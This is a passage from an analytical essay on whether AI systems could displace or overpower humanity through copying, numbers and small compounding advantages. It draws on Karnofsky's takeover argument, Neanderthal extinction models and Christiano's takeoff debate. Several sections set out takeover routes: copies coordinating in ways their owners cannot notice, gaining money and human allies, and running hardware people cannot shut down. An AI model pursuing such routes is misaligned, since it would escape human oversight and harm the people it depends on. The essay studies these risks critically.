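The opening offers strongly influenced the final deals. If agents tend to settle halfway between the two opening offers, a buyer who opens at $60 and a seller who opens at $120 settle at $90. If the seller opens at $140 instead, the price is $100, even though the seller understands the buyer no better. So an agent can be much better at analysing a negotiation and still earn its owner no more money, at least until it learns to use what it knows.

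### What copying changes

An expert negotiator or mathematician can do only one person's work, and each additional expert has to be trained separately. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as it has computing power for. In persuasion, for example, the tram campaign's 5,200 conversations would keep one canvasser busy for more than 1,200 hours, or about thirty working weeks, but copies of an AI system could hold them all in one evening.

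The same difference appears on a larger scale in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. According to Scientific American, its proof fills about 15,000 pages, or closer to 10,000 by some counts, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Even checking such work is slow for people. Specialists needed six years to put one part, the odd order theorem, into a form a computer could check, although the original proof of that theorem was only 255 pages long.

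OpenAI, by contrast, could assign more AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, and had a proof within days. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison of speed, but no group of human specialists could have grown so quickly. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to copies of an AI agent, because many can work on different parts of a problem at once and a computer can check each part.

Copies of an AI system are less useful where nothing else checks their work, because they tend to miss the same errors. If two people each miss a kind of error 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. Two copies of one AI system might both miss it nearly 10% of the time. Ten thousand copies can do far more work than one, but they may catch few errors that one would miss.

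### Whether numbers alone could defeat humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need to be far more intelligent than people to take control of the world. He thinks AI systems with roughly human skills could win if they were trying to disempower humanity and there were about as many of them as there are people. Many other arguments about AI taking control assume that it will be far more intelligent than people.

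Training an AI system takes so much more computing power than running it that the same chips can afterwards run a great many copies. If a company trains a system on a million chips, and each copy needs a tenth of a chip to work at human speed, the company can run ten million copies as soon as training ends. Working around the clock, they would do as much as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million copies, running for about a year. The copies could then earn money to buy more chips, or find ways to run on fewer.

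Karnofsky assumes that the copies are working together against people and asks what would happen next. His answer depends heavily on that assumption. Ten million copies spread evenly among ten thousand companies would be ten thousand separate workforces of a thousand, each with its own instructions. To act together, the copies would need a common aim and some way to communicate that their owners didn't notice or couldn't stop.

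AI systems that are copies of one another could find it easier to revolt together, since a system that would join a revolt in one office would probably join it in another. The similarity between copies could also help people defend against a revolt, because testing a few copies can reveal a great deal about all of them. Interviewing one soldier, by comparison, reveals little about the rest of an army.

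Access to hardware is the other large assumption. In the example above, matching the world's eight billion people one for one would take 800 million chips, and people own the factories, data centres and power stations. The copies would stop running as soon as they lost electricity. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could get money and human allies, and use them to set up computers that people couldn't easily shut down. That seems possible for human-level systems with enough time. It is much harder if their owners notice early, because at first the AIs depend on the people they are trying to defeat.

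Numbers matter a great deal in open fighting, as Lanchester's law describes, but historically they have mattered less in deciding who governs. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, administered nearly 300 million people, with the help of many more Indian clerks and soldiers. A small group can rule a very large one that isn't organised against it. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore more worrying if the AIs coordinate better than people do, and less worrying if they don't coordinate at all.

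### A 2% edge over a shared resource

AI systems might displace people without a fight if both depended on the same limited resource, such as land or electricity. Suppose two populations start with 5,000 members each on an island that can feed 10,000. In each generation, one population's growth factor is 2% larger than the other's, and the total stays at 10,000.

| Generations | Share of the faster-growing population | Members left in the other |
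|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 35 | 67% | 3,333 |
| 100 | 88% | 1,213 |
| 200 | 98% | 187 |
| 465 | 99.99% | 1 |

The shrinking group does nothing wrong and would have been fine by itself. Its rival's growth uses up the food it needs.

Without the limit, the same edge is much less harmful. If the slower population grows by 1% a generation and the other by about 3%, the slower one still has only 12% of the total after 100 generations, but it has grown from 5,000 members to about 13,500. Whether people should fear a growing AI economy therefore depends partly on whether it produces more of what people need or competes with them for it.

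A small advantage also compounds faster when generations are shorter. One hundred human generations take about 2,500 years. If businesses run by AI grew 2% faster each month than businesses run by people, and both began with equal shares of a limited electricity supply, the AI businesses would have 88% of it after 100 months, or just over eight years.

### Whether a small edge ended the Neanderthals

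Neanderthals lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived from Africa. In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated that a mortality difference of about 2% could have wiped them out in about 30 generations, or a thousand years.

That is much faster than in the island example, where a 2% edge leaves the slower group with 36% of the total after 30 generations. The effect of a small percentage edge depends on how often it applies. With a 2% edge in growth every year, one of two initially equal populations would reduce the other to one in 10,000 of the total in under 500 years.

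Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, makes a similar argument with simple equations for two species that share food and territory. The ratio of Neanderthals, $N$, to modern humans, $C$, is

$$\frac{N}{C} = A_0e^{-\beta(1-s)t}$$

where $A_0$ is the ratio at the start, $\beta$ is the Neanderthals' death rate, $s$ is the modern humans' death rate as a fraction of it, and $t$ is time in years. Flores concludes that a death rate only 0.3% to 0.8% lower would explain an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years.

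Flores counts the Neanderthals as extinct when the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. If the two populations began equal, Neanderthals would still be 27% of the total at that point. For them to fall to one in 10,000 in the same time, the modern humans' death rate would have to be roughly 3% to 7% lower than the Neanderthals'. That is still a small difference, and archaeologists might never find direct evidence of it.

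Other researchers doubt that modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, simulated small bands that die out at random and are each replaced by a copy of another band of either species. Modern bands keep arriving from Africa, so moderns can return to Europe if they die out there, but Neanderthals cannot. With enough time, the Neanderthals in the simulation always disappear, even though neither species is better at anything.

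Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, object that one-way migration may be a hidden advantage, since something must explain why only one species could move into the other's territory. In their model, 50 bands of each species stand in a line, and the two species compete for territory where they meet. The formula for the chess game applies here, with $k$ equal to 50. A species that wins 51% of these contests takes the whole line about 88% of the time, and one that wins 52% takes it about 98% of the time. With only five bands on each side, a species that wins 52% of the contests would take the line just 60% of the time.

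They also argue that chance works too slowly. For luck alone to replace the Neanderthals in 10,000 years, bands in the model would have to last only about four years each, which isn't long enough to raise a child. Modern humans also replaced Denisovans and other archaic humans. If each replacement were a coin toss, the chance of winning all three would be one in eight. Kolodny and Feldman, however, find that luck and migration fit the archaeological dates for a wide range of assumptions about the size and turnover of bands.

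Small numbers alone may have put the Neanderthals at risk of extinction. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthals who had the same abilities as modern humans and faced no competitors. A population of 1,000 still died out in every run if difficulty finding mates lengthened the gap between births from three years to four, a gap that is normal for some hunter-gatherers today.

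*Living on the edge* (Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2.7% fall in young Neanderthal women's fertility could have led to extinction in about 10,000 years. But the simulated population had a 26% chance of extinction even without that fall, which raised the chance to 53%. A fall of about 8% raised it to 93%.

Models that include more factors have favoured competition as the explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. In a simulation described in Archaeology magazine, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann and colleagues allowed for migration, interbreeding and rapid changes in climate, and concluded that competition with modern humans was responsible.

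Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, question whether researchers can separate these causes at all. A population may be small because the climate is harsh or because its competitors take most of the food, so small population size isn't a separate explanation from climate or competition. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the Neanderthals. The models show that a small edge could have been enough, but they don't establish that it was the actual cause.

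Kolodny and Feldman's model of Neanderthal replacement may be the most relevant to AI, because it shows how a group can lose without being worse at anything. An employer that tries AI and finds it disappointing can try again with the next version. If a profession stops training people in the meantime, there may eventually be nobody left to rehire. Unlike Neanderthals, who had no say in how many modern humans arrived, people can still decide how many AI systems to run and what to let them own.

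### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', and the two species share most of their biology. Yet there are about eight billion people and perhaps 250,000 chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' survival depends largely on human decisions. Some people conclude that a fairly small improvement in AI could leave humans in the chimpanzees' position.

Brain size is a poor measure of what gave humans their power. By that measure, humans' threefold lead over chimpanzees and their 32,000-fold lead in population give an amplification of about 9. But if the relevant capability is inventing technology and passing it on, chimpanzees have very little of it, so the human lead in capability is enormous and may not have been amplified at all.

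Paul Christiano's reply to the argument starts from a similar point. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so we shouldn't be surprised if some simple changes would have made them much better at these things. Once such abilities helped our ancestors survive, evolution started to select for them, and progress was quick.

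AI developers, by contrast, select for useful abilities from the beginning. *Changing selection pressures argument*, a short account of Christiano's reasoning, explains why this suggests steadier progress. Developers who are always trying to make AI better at science should find the simple improvements as they go. Unlike a chimpanzee, an AI somewhat below human level would then already be a useful scientist, so people would have some warning before AI overtook them.

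The reply holds only if developers do not overlook simple changes with large effects. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* says that such changes obviously existed for chimpanzees, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether AI developers would miss similar ones. They have arguably missed some for a while. For example, training models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1, was a fairly simple idea that improved them greatly. DeepSeek matched o1 within four months, so an overlooked idea of this kind may cause a jump in capability without giving its discoverer a long lead.

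People have had roughly their present brains for most of the past 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time there were at most a few million of them, living as hunter-gatherers. Much of their power over chimpanzees came later, as each generation added to the tools and knowledge it inherited. AI systems can copy what they learn far more quickly than people can teach it, so they might not need thousands of years to build up power in the same way.

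Christiano's argument is mainly about how suddenly AI will improve, and it is less reassuring about where the improvement will end. Human technology developed gradually, but that does not help a chimpanzee whose forest becomes a farm. Gradual progress in AI would help people only if they used the warning it gave them to keep control of the resources they depend on.
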